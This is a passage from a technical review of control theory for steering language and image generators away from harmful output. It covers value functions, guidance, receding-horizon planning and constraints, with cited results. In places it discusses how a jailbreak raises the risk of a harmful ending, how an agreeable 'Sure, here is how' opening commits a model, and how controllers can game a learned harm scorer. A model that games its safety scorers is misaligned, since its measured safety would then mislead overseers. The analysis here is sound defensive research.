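The first term in braces is the effect of the drift and the push, the second is the average effect of the noise, and the third is the penalty on the push. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u^* = -\tfrac1\beta\sigma^\top\nabla V$. The best push points towards lower $V$ and weakens as $\beta$ rises.

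Substituting $u^*$ back into the equation leaves a term in the squared gradient of $V$, which makes the equation nonlinear. The substitution $V = -\beta\log h$ removes it. The noise term then produces an equal squared term with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. What remains is linear:

$$\partial_t h + \mu^\top\nabla h + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top\nabla^2 h) = 0, \qquad h_1 = e^{-c/\beta}$$

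Its solution is $h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[e^{-c(X_1)/\beta} \mid X_t = x]$, the same average as for text, taken over runs of the original sampler without control. The best input is

$$u_t^* = \sigma_t^\top\nabla\log h_t$$

The formula lets the designer find the best control by studying the uncontrolled model. But a linear equation can still be far too large to solve. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 dimensions. Dandapanthula and Boffi also cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

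The sampler also draws the first noise before the controller can act, so the controller cannot favour promising starts. The formula therefore produces $p^*$ only if the finished image is independent of the starting noise. Dandapanthula and Boffi achieve this with the schedule $\sigma_t = \sqrt{2(1-t)/t}$, which adds enough early noise to erase the influence of the start. Because $\sigma_t$ grows without limit as $t$ approaches 0, practical samplers use milder schedules. In the bell-curve case, those schedules move the average image too little and leave too much variety. Flow models add no noise, but they can still use the result by adding $\tfrac12\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top\nabla\log h_t$ to their velocity.

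### Learning the value function

Nobody can compute $h$ exactly for a real language model, because there are too many possible endings to average over. One alternative is to train a second network to estimate the value of a half-finished text. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with RE-Control, described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*. They had the original model write several answers to each training prompt and scored the finished answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. They then trained the second network, which had two or three layers, on the language model's activations. Its target was the reward at the final token and its own estimate for the next token at every earlier one.

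During generation, RE-Control computes how the estimated value changes with the last layer's activations, and moves them a few small steps in the direction that raises the value. The model then draws the next token from the altered activations. Kong and colleagues include a penalty $\lambda\sum_t\|u_t\|^2$ in their objective, but the algorithm never evaluates it. Instead, the small step size and limited number of steps are supposed to keep the input $u_t$ small.

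Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control on a dataset of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 preferred the answers of Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot, to the dataset's preferred answers 57.6% of the time without RE-Control and 75.6% with it. A fixed steering vector reached 64.3%. A token-reweighting method with a learned scorer reached 74.6%, but took 32 hours to complete the test, compared with 51 minutes for RE-Control. These results are good evidence for learning a value function, although the measure mixes helpfulness with safety and does not show how many dangerous answers remained.

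RE-Control departs from the theory in two ways. First, its squared effort measures distance between activations, which is no longer equivalent to a KL divergence, so two changes to the activations of the same size can affect the token probabilities by very different amounts. Second, its network learns the expected reward of the unsteered model from states that the unsteered model visits, so its estimate is likely to become less reliable the further the controller moves the activations.

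Later results fit this concern. In *Pref-CTRL*, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) used the same approach with 100 gradient steps per token, and found that taking larger steps, or more of them, lowered the average reward. They also trained the value network to separate preferred from rejected answers more sharply. On the harmlessness dataset with Vicuna-7B, this change alone reduced the win rate from 85.4% to 82.5%, according to one of their three judges. Ashrafi and colleagues suggest that the controller was over-optimising the estimate. Adding a training term that keeps the estimates for generated answers close to those for preferred ones brought the win rate back to 85.6%. Conventional fine-tuning reached 89.0%. The full method gained more on a dataset of Reddit questions, where its win rate rose from 66.8% to 73.5% according to another judge.

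Average reward can be a poor measure of safety, as an example that Ashrafi and colleagues present as an improvement shows. When asked about sneaking into a cinema after closing time, the steered model still replied that some people try it, then warned of the risks and recommended using the proper entrance.

### Predicting or sampling the clean image

In a diffusion model, the controller can estimate the final reward with less computation, because the network already predicts the clean image at every step. The controller scores that prediction as if it were the finished image. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) contrasts this one-step method with running several complete continuations and combining their rewards. The one-step method is popular because it needs no extra training and little extra computation.

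However, the predicted image is an average of all the final images that are still possible. If half of them show a violent scene and half show an empty street, the prediction is a blur of the two, and a classifier may not detect any violence in it. The classifier's score for the predicted image can therefore be very different from its average score over the possible final images.

Sampling avoids the blur, but with only one continuation, the controller in effect replaces $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-c/\beta}]$ with $-\mathbb{E}[c]/\beta$, the expected-harm rule from the token example. It pushes as though no later step will help. In the bell-curve case of Dandapanthula and Boffi, scoring the predicted clean image gives the same push, because the spread of the endings does not depend on the current image.

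One-sample guidance also overshoots the target, in addition to cutting the variance too far. With $\beta = 1$ and data of variance 1, it moves the average 108% of the way to the target point, whereas exact guidance would move it 67%. Extra samples correct this only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the distance between the results of $k$-sample and one-sample guidance grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log k}$.

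They propose reducing the guidance strength while the ending is still uncertain. If $1/\beta$ is the intended strength and $v_t$ is the remaining variance of the clean image, the corrected strength is

$$\frac{1/\beta}{1 + 2v_t/\beta}$$

With the same values as before, guidance starts at a third of full strength, rises to half at the midpoint and reaches full strength only at the end. This schedule is exact when the data follow a bell curve with equal variance in every direction. For real images the variance is unknown, so the user has to tune it.

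Tests on FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, suggest that the correction also helps outside the simple case. When Dandapanthula and Boffi rewarded blueness, ordinary guidance turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue image without the artist or the candles. The corrected version was very blue but kept both. Across their tests, the correction limited such distortions as well as or better than eight-sample guidance, with an eighth of the computation per step. A safety controller could fail in the same way by lowering a violence score through erasing the subject of the picture.

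### Yes-or-no harm and separate groups of images

Weaker guidance does not help if the controller has to choose between separate kinds of image. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse two equally likely groups of images, one of which incurs a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, exact guidance would put 88% of the images in the group without the penalty. Guidance estimated from any finite number of samples leaves the split at 50/50, because a yes-or-no score has no slope within either group. Generating three guided images and keeping the one with the best score would raise the share in the better group to 87.5%. Real classifiers usually give graded scores, but tests on FLUX.1 showed a similar pattern. When the reward depended on whether a sign carried the right words, choosing the best of several runs improved the results much more than correcting the guidance strength did.

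A controller can also work without slopes. *Training-free Controllable Human Motion Generation under Heterogeneous Constraints* (Hui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the optimal input so that it requires only the scores of finished samples. The controller runs several continuations and averages the noise from the first step of each, with weights $e^{-c/\beta}$. If a noise value of +1 leads to an unsafe ending and −1 to a safe one, the weights are 0.135 and 1, and the average is −0.76. The controller therefore pushes towards the safe ending even though the test gives only a yes or no. The method fails when all the continuations end the same way, because their weights are then equal and the average is only noise.

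### Correcting the predicted image

Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026), in *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, keep the one-step prediction but try to repair it. Their argument starts from an upper bound on the value function. Leaving out a term that they use to search for rare samples, and writing $q$ for any guess at the distribution of endings, the bound is

$$V_t(x) \le \mathbb{E}_q[c] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid X_t = x)\big)$$

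Ordinary one-step guidance lowers the first term without accounting for the second. The controller can therefore lower the score by steering towards predicted images that the original model would be very unlikely to produce.

Stein Diffusion Guidance generates a group of images together. At each step, it predicts their clean versions and moves these towards final images that are probable under the model, while a repulsive force keeps them from all becoming alike. It then adds noise to return the corrected images to the current noise level, and applies guidance.

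The correction helped most when the targets were rare. In a search for new molecules likely to bind to a protein called 5ht1b, it raised the share of successful candidates from 0.03% to 22.7%, compared with 18.7% for an earlier guidance method. For images, it raised the share that matched the requested label from 48.2% to 54.0%. However, a standard measure of difference from real images worsened from 89.5 to 105.4, even though the method is meant to keep samples realistic. The corresponding measure improved when the task was to sharpen blurred images. The correction added 36% to the running time for images and 85% for molecules. None of these tests measured harmful content.

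### What the penalty buys, and what it leaves possible

With a yes-or-no harm cost, exact tilting leaves the relative probabilities of all safe outputs unchanged. If the original model was twice as likely to produce one safe output as another, the controlled model is too. The penalty therefore preserves the quality and variety of the original model's safe outputs.

It also limits the damage from errors in the harm score. When costs are never negative, tilting can multiply the probability of an output by at most $1/Z$, which is 1.42 in the token example. But a harmful output that the classifier scores as safe receives the full increase. If the original model produced such outputs 1% of the time, the controlled model would produce them 1.4% of the time, even though the measured harm would fall.

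An expected cost can also hide rare disasters. A system whose harm score is always 0.1 has the same average as one that scores 0 in 99 cases and 10 in the hundredth. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) therefore adds a term for the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share of the total. For the worst 5%, it is 0.1 for the first system and 2 for the second. The paper shows that the same tilting formula applies after a change to the cost and a search for one threshold. In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method improved the worst outcomes and kept the average cost competitive, although the rewards measured appearance and file size rather than harm. For yes-or-no harm that is rarer than the chosen share, the new term only multiplies the harm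 cost by a constant, so it is mainly useful when some harms are much worse than others.

If $\beta$ is positive and the harm cost is finite, the optimal controller cannot make harm impossible. The factor $e^{-c/\beta}$ is always above zero, so every output that the original model can produce keeps some probability. When the probability of harm is close to zero, reducing it further adds more to the KL penalty than it removes from the expected harm cost. In the token example, eliminating unsafe endings completely would require a divergence of only 0.42, but doing so is never optimal under this objective.

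The remaining risk depends heavily on the prompt, because tilting multiplies the original odds of an unsafe ending by a fixed factor. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 0.135, which cuts a 34% risk to 6.5%, but cuts a risk that a jailbreak has raised to 99% only to 93%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would reduce these risks to about one in 43,000 and one in 220 if the controller knew $h$ exactly. An absolute limit on the risk requires a constraint instead of a penalty. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports that, in a maze, guidance reduced the average number of violations from 46 to 26, while a constraint on the finished path reduced it to 0.45.

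## Deciding how far to look ahead

The value function would tell a controller all it needs to know about the future, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. Receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, uses a short plan instead and keeps renewing it. At every step, the controller goes through the same routine:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Predict where different sequences of inputs would take the state over the next $H$ steps.
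3. Choose the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Apply only the first input of that sequence.
5. Discard the rest of the plan and start again from the new state.

The number $H$ is called the horizon. Carrying out the whole plan would be open-loop control, while replanning closes the loop because each plan starts from a new measurement. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, dates the idea to 1963 and its first industrial success to the chemical plants of the 1970s, which changed slowly enough for the computers of the time to finish each new plan before it was needed. Speed is a problem again with generators, because every prediction requires running a large network.

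### Why a short plan can choose badly

Suppose a model can continue an answer in two ways. Option A is an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is how", which is nearly harmless on its own but commits the model to what follows. Its risk of harm is 0.05 now and 0.6 at the next step. Option B names a dangerous substance to warn about it, and its risk is 0.15 now and 0.1 at the next step.

A one-step planner picks A because its first-step risk is 5%, compared with 15% for B. A two-step planner picks B because its total risk over both steps is $1 - 0.85 \times 0.9 = 23.5\%$, compared with $1 - 0.95 \times 0.4 = 62\%$ for A.

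A two-step planner would make the same kind of mistake if the danger came at the third step. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, points out that a long enough document exceeds any fixed horizon, and suggests adapting the horizon to the text. The other remedy is to keep the plan short and add an estimate of what comes after it. If the one-step planner's cost included the later risks of 0.6 and 0.1, it would choose B too.

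A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can also reach a state where no available input satisfies the constraints. Take the toy risk score again, $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$, with inputs between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, and require the score to stay at or below 1. A one-step planner that minimises effort applies no input as long as the next score is permitted, so from 0.45 the score rises to 0.54, 0.65, 0.78 and 0.93. At the next step, even the full correction of $-0.1$ gives 1.02, which is over the limit.

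The mistake happened at the first step. Above 0.5, the score grows by more than 0.1 per step, so no sequence of permitted inputs can stop it. From 0.54, applying the full correction at every step would only delay the breach until the fourteenth step, and a planner would have to look that far ahead to detect that the breach was unavoidable.

### Terminal sets and terminal costs

A terminal set makes such a long horizon unnecessary. In the toy system, the designer can require every plan to end with a score between 0 and 0.5. From any score in that range, some permitted input keeps it there, so the controller can always extend the plan by another step. Having a permitted plan now therefore guarantees one at the next step, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility. Under this rule, even the one-step planner holds the score at 0.5, by subtracting 0.04 at the first step and 0.1 at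 each later one.

Grüne gives the general conditions and credits a survey by Mayne and colleagues from 2000 as probably the first to develop them systematically. Let $\ell(x,u)$ be the cost of one step, which must grow with the distance from the target, and let $F(x)$ be a terminal cost that the planner adds for the state where the plan ends. For every state $x$ in the terminal set $X_0$, there must be a permitted input $u$ with

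$$f(x,u) \in X_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(f(x,u)) \le F(x) - \ell(x,u)$$

This is enough because a new plan can be made from the previous one by deleting the step just carried out and adding one at the end. The condition on $X_0$ ensures that this new plan is permitted, and the condition on $F$ ensures that the cost of the added step is no greater than the resulting fall in the terminal cost. The new plan's total cost is therefore lower than the old plan's by at least the cost of the deleted step, and the best new plan's cost is no higher. The cost keeps falling until the state settles at the target.

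A long enough horizon can do the same job without a terminal set or a terminal cost. Suppose that the best plan of any length costs at most $\gamma$ times the cheapest possible single step from the same state. Grüne's formula then reduces to

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(\gamma-1)^H}{\gamma^{H-1} - (\gamma-1)^{H-1}}$$

The controller is stable if $\alpha > 0$, and its total cost is at most $1/\alpha$ times the optimum. For $\gamma = 3$, a horizon of three steps gives no guarantee. Four steps guarantee stability, but the cost could be up to 6.3 times the optimum. This bound falls to 2.0 times with five steps and 1.06 times with ten.

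These conditions only partly apply to generators. An image is finished after a fixed number of steps, so long-run convergence is not a concern, and a plan that always extends to the finished image already includes the true final cost. A shorter plan needs a terminal cost to account for the remaining steps.

Feasibility is easier to achieve than in the toy system because the diffusion and flow methods described below penalize large inputs but don't limit their size. In principle, the last step can therefore always jump into the permitted set. This should worry a designer, because the jump can happen no matter how much it distorts the picture.

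If a chatbot's controller may end the answer at any point, the set of all prefixes that contain nothing harmful is a natural terminal set. Stopping keeps the text in that set but truncates the answer.

### Planning to the end of the image

Looking ahead requires extra computation, as an early attempt with images shows. In *Conditional Diffusion with Less Explicit Guidance via Model Predictive Control*, Shen, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2022) wanted to steer Stable Diffusion with guidance at only five steps. At other steps, they simulated the unguided model forward to a point where guidance was available and computed how changing the current image would affect the result.

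The direction of this approximate push almost matched the true one (cosine similarity above 0.99) when the simulation covered half of the denoising process. The similarity stayed above 0.80 when the simulation covered nine tenths. However, the memory needed to compute the push grows with the number of simulated steps, and about ten steps exceeded the 80 gigabytes on the graphics card used. Small errors in the push also accumulated, especially under strong guidance, and the images drifted away from the fully guided ones.

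Webber, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control*, turned the idea into a proper receding-horizon controller for flow models, called MPC-Flow. It minimises squared effort plus $\lambda\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cost of the finished image and $\lambda$ its weight. They prove two results, both of which follow from the principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal:

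- If every plan covers all of the remaining time, replanning gives the same inputs as one optimal plan made at the start.
- If every plan covers only the next step, the inputs are still optimal, provided the terminal cost is the true value function.

The proofs assume continuous time and exact solutions, but the working versions use discrete steps and approximate solutions. When MPC-Flow plans to the end, it divides the remaining time into a few coarse steps, which become finer as the end approaches. When it plans only the next step, it approximates the value function by scoring the network's one-step prediction of the clean image. Webber and colleagues checked this approximation in a two-dimensional test where they could compute the true value function, and found that it was poor at early times and better later.

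The fastest version covers all of the remaining time in one coarse step. With $v$ as the network's velocity, it chooses the input $u$ that minimises

$$(1-t)\|u\|^2 + \lambda\,\Phi\big(x + (1-t)(v+u)\big)$$

The network computes $v$ once, before the optimisation starts, so the controller never has to differentiate through the network. This saves most of the memory but leaves out how the push will change the network's output.

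The final result can fall short of the controller's prediction if the network's estimate doesn't respond to the controller's inputs. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2 at $t = 0.5$, the network estimates a final value of 0.8, and the target is 0.6. With $\Phi = (x - 0.6)^2$ and $\lambda = 2$, the best input is $-0.2$, which gives a predicted final brightness of 0.7. But if the network keeps estimating 0.8 regardless of the input, each later step cancels the earlier pushes. Only the last push affects the result, and after five steps the pixel ends at 0.77.

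The next-step version does better here because it runs the network on the pushed pixel. Early pushes make no difference to the final brightness it predicts, so it applies none until the last step. It also ends at 0.77, which is optimal in this case, with a third of the effort. Real networks don't cancel early pushes this completely, but they do pull images back towards those that are likely under the model.

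Webber and colleagues compared the versions on damaged photographs of faces. FlowGrad and OC-Flow are earlier methods that optimise the whole trajectory at once, and PnP-Flow is a restoration method that doesn't use optimal control. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher means closer to the original photograph.

| Method | Removing noise | Doubling resolution | Removing complex blur | Seconds per image |
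|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGrad | 26.1 | 29.7 | 20.0 | 316 |
| OC-Flow | 19.4 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 235 |
| MPC-Flow, to the end in three coarse steps | 29.1 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 175 |
| MPC-Flow, to the end in one coarse step | 27.3 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 2 |
| MPC-Flow, next step only | 31.6 | 31.9 | 25.4 | 89 |
| PnP-Flow | 32.5 | 31.5 | 22.2 | 6 |

The version with the shortest control horizon did best among the planners, so a reasonable guess at the end of the trajectory helped more than a longer plan. In Webber and colleagues' own results, the one-coarse-step version lost to both FlowGrad and OC-Flow at doubling resolution and removing complex blur, although they write that all their variants consistently beat those two methods. PnP-Flow, which does no planning of this kind, beat every version at removing noise and took six seconds.

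The version with a single coarse step is still the one that scales. Webber and colleagues ran it on FLUX.2, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, using a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. To fit the model on the card, they had to store its weights at low precision, which makes differentiating through it inaccurate. The task was to colour a black-and-white image without changing its brightness pattern. Control raised the score from 18.0 to 23.8 decibels and the time from 53 to 101 seconds, while memory use hardly changed.

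### A short control horizon with a constraint on the finished image

A designer may want a firm limit on the finished image instead of a penalty. Such a limit is hard to use with a short plan, because it doesn't directly constrain an image two steps from now. *ConicFlow* (Khalafi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling this. One applies the limit to the half-finished image at the end of the plan. The other lets the unsteered model complete the image from that point and applies the limit to the result. With the second method, ConicFlow can optimise just two steps and still check the limit at the end of all eight.

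To enforce a constraint $h(x) \le 0$, ConicFlow adds $\mu\,h(x)$ to the cost and adjusts the weight $\mu$ as it goes:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,h(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the predicted final image and $\eta$ is a step size. While the prediction violates the limit, $\mu$ grows and the controller steers more strongly toward meeting it. Once the prediction is strictly within the limit, $\mu$ shrinks. The weight $\mu$ carries over from one plan to the next, so a constraint that was hard to meet early on starts the next plan with a high weight.

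Khalafi and colleagues prove that planning $H$ of $N$ steps is at most $C(N-H)/N$ worse than planning all of them. In the version that checks the half-finished image, $C$ grows with how far the model moves the image after the plan ends. In the version that predicts the final image, $C$ depends on how much the remaining steps magnify small changes.

The proof requires the model's update to be affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), but a real image generator's update is not. It also assumes that every short problem has a solution with some margin. Classical theory uses the terminal set to prove that a solution will keep existing.

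The experiments used FLUX.1 to edit pictures, for example to make a man in a portrait smile, with learned scorers to judge the result. Khalafi and colleagues varied the horizon over four prompts and six settings of the effort penalty:

| Horizon (of 8 steps) | Median gain in score | Median effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.98 | 78.5 |
| 2 | 4.45 | 68.7 |
| 4 | 4.39 | 70.6 |
| 6 | 4.67 | 90.3 |
| 8 | 4.95 | 101.4 |

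Looking two steps ahead instead of one improved both the gain and the effort. Going from two to eight raised the gain by 11% but the effort by 48%, and Khalafi and colleagues judge two steps the best of the five horizons on the combined objective. Predicting the final image helped more than planning extra steps, as it did with MPC-Flow. In a separate comparison, scoring the predicted final image instead of the half-finished one raised the median gain from 3.25 to 4.79 and lowered the effort from 86.9 to 68.7, though it took 2.6 times as long.

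In the constrained tests, the finished image had to score 10% to 50% higher than the unedited one, sometimes on three attributes at once. ConicFlow met these requirements in nearly all cases, with up to 20 times less effort than HardFlow, an earlier constrained method. Khalafi and colleagues had to change some of HardFlow's settings to keep it stable, so it is uncertain how large the advantage is.

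Meeting the limit also shows only that the output received an acceptable score. The paper reports that no method turned a green field red, yet ConicFlow's largest average gain on each of the three scorers came from the prompt for a field of red poppies. A safety classifier used as the scorer could make the same kind of error.

### Constraints with an exact formula

Robot plans avoid the problem of unreliable scorers, because the designer can write down exactly where the obstacles are. In DiRecT, the method for planning safe robot paths by Giaretta and colleagues, a diffusion model turns noise into a whole path. Each denoising step has four stages:

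1. Take an ordinary denoising step.
2. Predict the clean path from the result.
3. Find the path closest to this prediction that satisfies every constraint.
4. Shift the noisy path by the same correction, multiplied by $\alpha_t$, the factor by which the model scales the clean path at that noise level.

If the predicted path cuts 20 centimetres into an obstacle and $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the noisy path moves by 10 centimetres. Earlier methods force every noisy path to obey the constraints, which distorts the sampling for no benefit because the robot will follow only the clean path.

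In a maze with extra obstacles, 97 of 100 runs with DiRecT avoided collisions, compared with 22 for a method that corrects the noisy path at every step and 4 for ordinary guidance. In a narrower maze, 94 runs with DiRecT avoided collisions, compared with 78 for the every-step method, but the every-step method's score for completing the task was a tenth of DiRecT's.

The last stage returns a path from the permitted set, so the final path is safe if the solver finds a solution to the last problem, however poor the earlier predictions were. This guarantee covers only the plan, and a robot can drift off its path, so Giaretta and colleagues added a linear model of the robot's movement as a further constraint. In a separate test with a robot arm, all 100 runs were safe. The controller carried out only the first part of each path before generating a new one, which adds a second receding-horizon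 loop around the denoising.

An image generator could use the same method to enforce a limit on average brightness, for example. But nobody has an exact formula for the set of harmless images, and if a learned classifier were the constraint, the guarantee would again be only as reliable as the classifier.

### Simulating continuations of a text

A text planner cannot change a token slightly, so it samples several continuations and compares them. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Predictive-Decoding, in which each step is a line of reasoning, a line of code or an action rather than a token. Before each step, the model writes multiple continuations, each several steps long, and the method turns each continuation's score into a weight $w_i$. It then picks one continuation at random with probability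 proportional to its weight, keeps only the first step and repeats.

Ma and colleagues used the model's own probability for the continuation as the score. For safety, a designer could use $w_i = e^{-c_i/\beta}$, where $c_i$ is the harm cost of continuation $i$. With very many continuations that all ran to the end of the answer, the chosen first steps would follow the tilted distribution exactly. A step $a$ appears among the samples with probability $p(a)$ and has average weight $h(a)$, so the method selects it in proportion to $p(a)h(a)$. If the continuations stop early, harm beyond the horizon doesn't affect the choice.

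The paper's case for looking ahead rests partly on a measurement of short-sightedness. Ma and colleagues call an answer myopic if a search can find another whose total probability is more than 0.01 higher. Of the answers that Llama-3-8B, a small language model, gave to a set of school mathematics problems, 63% were myopic. The measure separates correct answers from wrong ones only weakly, since 57% of correct answers were myopic, compared with 77% of wrong ones.

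Later work gives mixed evidence on how far ahead models plan internally. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on an artificial grammar mainly encodes information about the next few tokens. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing poetry, chooses candidate rhyme words well before the end of the line. But a model that plans its rhymes is not planning to minimise an operator's harm cost, so the controller would have to look ahead itself.

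A more useful finding for safety is that when Llama-3-8B made a mistake in a mathematics problem, its score for the first wrong step was about the same as for correct steps, and the difference became clear only a few steps later. Showing GPT-3.5 three future steps raised the correlation between its ratings and those of human judges from 0.13 to 0.29 in simulated household tasks, but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on the mathematics problems.

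Predictive-Decoding raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.3% to 78.5%. Most of the gain came without much look-ahead:

| Steps of look-ahead | Mathematics | Programming | Compute, relative to ordinary generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary generation) | 71.3% | 44.3% | 1 |
| 1 | 77.0% | 45.1% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 76.4% | 48.8% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 77.9% | 52.4% | 14.4 |
| 6 | 78.5% | 57.3% | 21.5 |

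Programming results improved steadily with a longer horizon, perhaps because an early line of code restricts what later ones can do. For mathematics, another method in the same paper used less compute than look-ahead. It generated eight complete answers and took the most common result, which reached 80.9% with eight times the compute of ordinary generation. On a harder set of mathematics problems, look-ahead scored 34.0% and this vote scored 31.8%. None of these tests measured harmful output.

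Several later methods build on similar ideas. *LLMPC* (2025) asks a language model for several complete plans, simulates each, and carries out up to $H$ steps of the one that scores best before planning again. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) goes back to choosing single tokens. *CARE* (2025) checks recent tokens instead of looking ahead. It holds them in a buffer while a second model checks them, and if they seem unsafe, it deletes them, has the first model write a critique of them, and generates again. Correction adds computation only when the check fails, but it works only on text the user has not yet seen.

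### What look-ahead costs, and when to learn the value instead

The measured costs range from about twice to about 300 times those of generation without control.

| Method and task | What stands in for the rest of the generation | Cost relative to no control |
|---|---|---|
| MPC-Flow, one coarse step, colouring with FLUX.2 | Straight line to the final image | 1.9 times the time |
| DiRecT, robot arm | Predicted clean path | 3 times the time |
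| DiRecT, two mazes | Predicted clean path | 56 and 306 times the time |
| ConicFlow, editing with FLUX.1 | Simulation of all remaining steps | Roughly 80 to 200 times the time |
| Predictive-Decoding, mathematics | Nothing beyond six steps | 21.5 times the compute |
| Predictive-Decoding, household tasks, Llama-3.1-70B | Nothing beyond the horizon | 52 times the compute |

DiRecT's figures differ so much because the general-purpose solver it used for the mazes had to work around many obstacles, so most of that time has little to do with the diffusion model. For ConicFlow, the network itself is the main expense. The number of network evaluations for an image of $N$ steps, according to Khalafi and colleagues, is

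$$n\left(\frac{N(N-1)}{2} + H\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of optimisation rounds per step. With $N = 8$ and $n = 24$, a horizon of one needs 696 evaluations and a horizon of eight needs 864, so the horizon hardly matters. Simulating the remaining steps accounts for nearly all of the total, and that part grows with the square of $N$. With 50 denoising steps it would be 29,400 evaluations.

One way to avoid this is to train a network that jumps from a half-finished image to the final one in a single call. ConicFlow used such a network for its constrained tests. It also replaced the simulation with a single jump when it tested different horizons, so the formula probably understates how much a longer horizon adds in that test.

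A learned value function goes further and predicts the final cost without producing the final image. Webber and colleagues decided against one because it needs training for every new objective, which isn't worthwhile if a user wants to restore a single photograph. Training makes more sense for a safety controller, whose objective stays the same for millions of answers.

If an answer has ten sentences of 20 tokens each, and the model samples eight continuations of up to six sentences before every sentence, it generates 7,200 tokens to produce an answer of 200. If training a value function instead takes 100,000 sampled answers, or 20 million tokens, saving 7,000 tokens per answer would make up for the training after roughly 2,900 answers. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to train and run the small value network.

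For some objectives, the value can be computed almost entirely before generation. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text in which a small set of hidden states determines the next word. It works backwards from the end of the text to estimate, for each hidden state, how well the remaining text is likely to satisfy the objective. During generation it combines these estimates with the language model's probabilities, which takes negligible time per token. The method requires an objective that is a product of separate scores for each token. This suits an objective like avoiding insults, but not one like avoiding instructions for making a poison, which can consist entirely of harmless words.

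A learned value function also handles rare harm better than simulation does. If 5% of the possible endings are harmful, eight sampled continuations will all be harmless 66% of the time, and the controller will not intervene. A value network can pool evidence from thousands of similar prefixes. It is weaker on unfamiliar prompts, such as a new jailbreak, because it has no similar prefixes to learn from. Simulation has an advantage there because it runs the actual model on the actual prompt.

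A designer can combine the two by simulating a sentence or two and then applying the value function to the resulting text. By then the intended answer may be clear enough for the network to detect, even if the prompt was not.

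## Choosing the steps and layers at which to act

A planner with a good model of the generator computes how hard to push at each step. Many controllers are simpler, and their designer has to choose the steps and layers in advance. The toy risk score, $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$, shows how much the choice of step can matter. Without control, the score rises from 1 to 2.07 in four steps. Each of the three later updates multiplies a push at step 0 by 1.2, so a push of 1 moves the final score by $1.2^3 = 1.73$. The same push moves it by 1.44 at step 1, 1.2 at step 2 and 1 at step 3.

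Call these four numbers the gains, $g_k$, and suppose that the controller has to lower the final score from 2.07 to 1, a change of $d = 1.07$. The sizes of its pushes must satisfy $\sum_k g_k u_k = d$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$d^2 = \Big(\sum_k g_k u_k\Big)^2 \le \sum_k g_k^2\ \sum_k u_k^2$$

so the squared effort $\sum_k u_k^2$ cannot be less than $d^2/\sum_k g_k^2$. It equals this minimum when every push is proportional to its gain:

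$$u_k = \frac{d\,g_k}{\sum_j g_j^2}$$

The squared gains add up to 7.50. The best pushes are therefore 0.247, 0.206, 0.172 and 0.143, and their total squared effort is 0.154. A controller that acts only at the last step needs a push of 1.07, for a squared effort of 1.153.

If the factor is 0.8 instead of 1.2, the effect of each push fades over later steps. The gains become 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, so the last push has the most effect. For each system, the table gives the squared effort of several schedules as a multiple of the minimum.

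| When the controller pushes | Factor 1.2 | Factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, in proportion to the gains | 1 | 1 |
| Every step, equally | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| First step only | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Last step only | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Equal pushes work well here because the gains differ little over four steps. If the gain changed by a factor of 1.2 per step, equal pushes would require 1.9 times the minimum control effort over 20 steps and 18 times the minimum over 200.

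### The controllability Gramian

The same sum works when the state is a vector. For a linear system $x_{k+1} = A_k x_k + B_k u_k$ with $K$ steps, the matrix $\Phi_k = A_{K-1}\cdots A_{k+1}$ carries the effect of a push at step $k$ to the end. The controllability Gramian is

$$W = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \Phi_k B_k B_k^\top \Phi_k^\top$$

and the least squared effort that moves the final state by a vector $d$ is $d^\top W^{-1} d$. In the toy system, $W$ is the number 7.50. In general, it gives a separate price for each direction. Directions with large eigenvalues are cheap to move in, and a direction with an eigenvalue of zero is out of reach. The Gramian therefore adds a cost to the yes-or-no question of reachability. If only one measured output $y = Cx$ matters, the sum of squared gains is $CWC^\top$.

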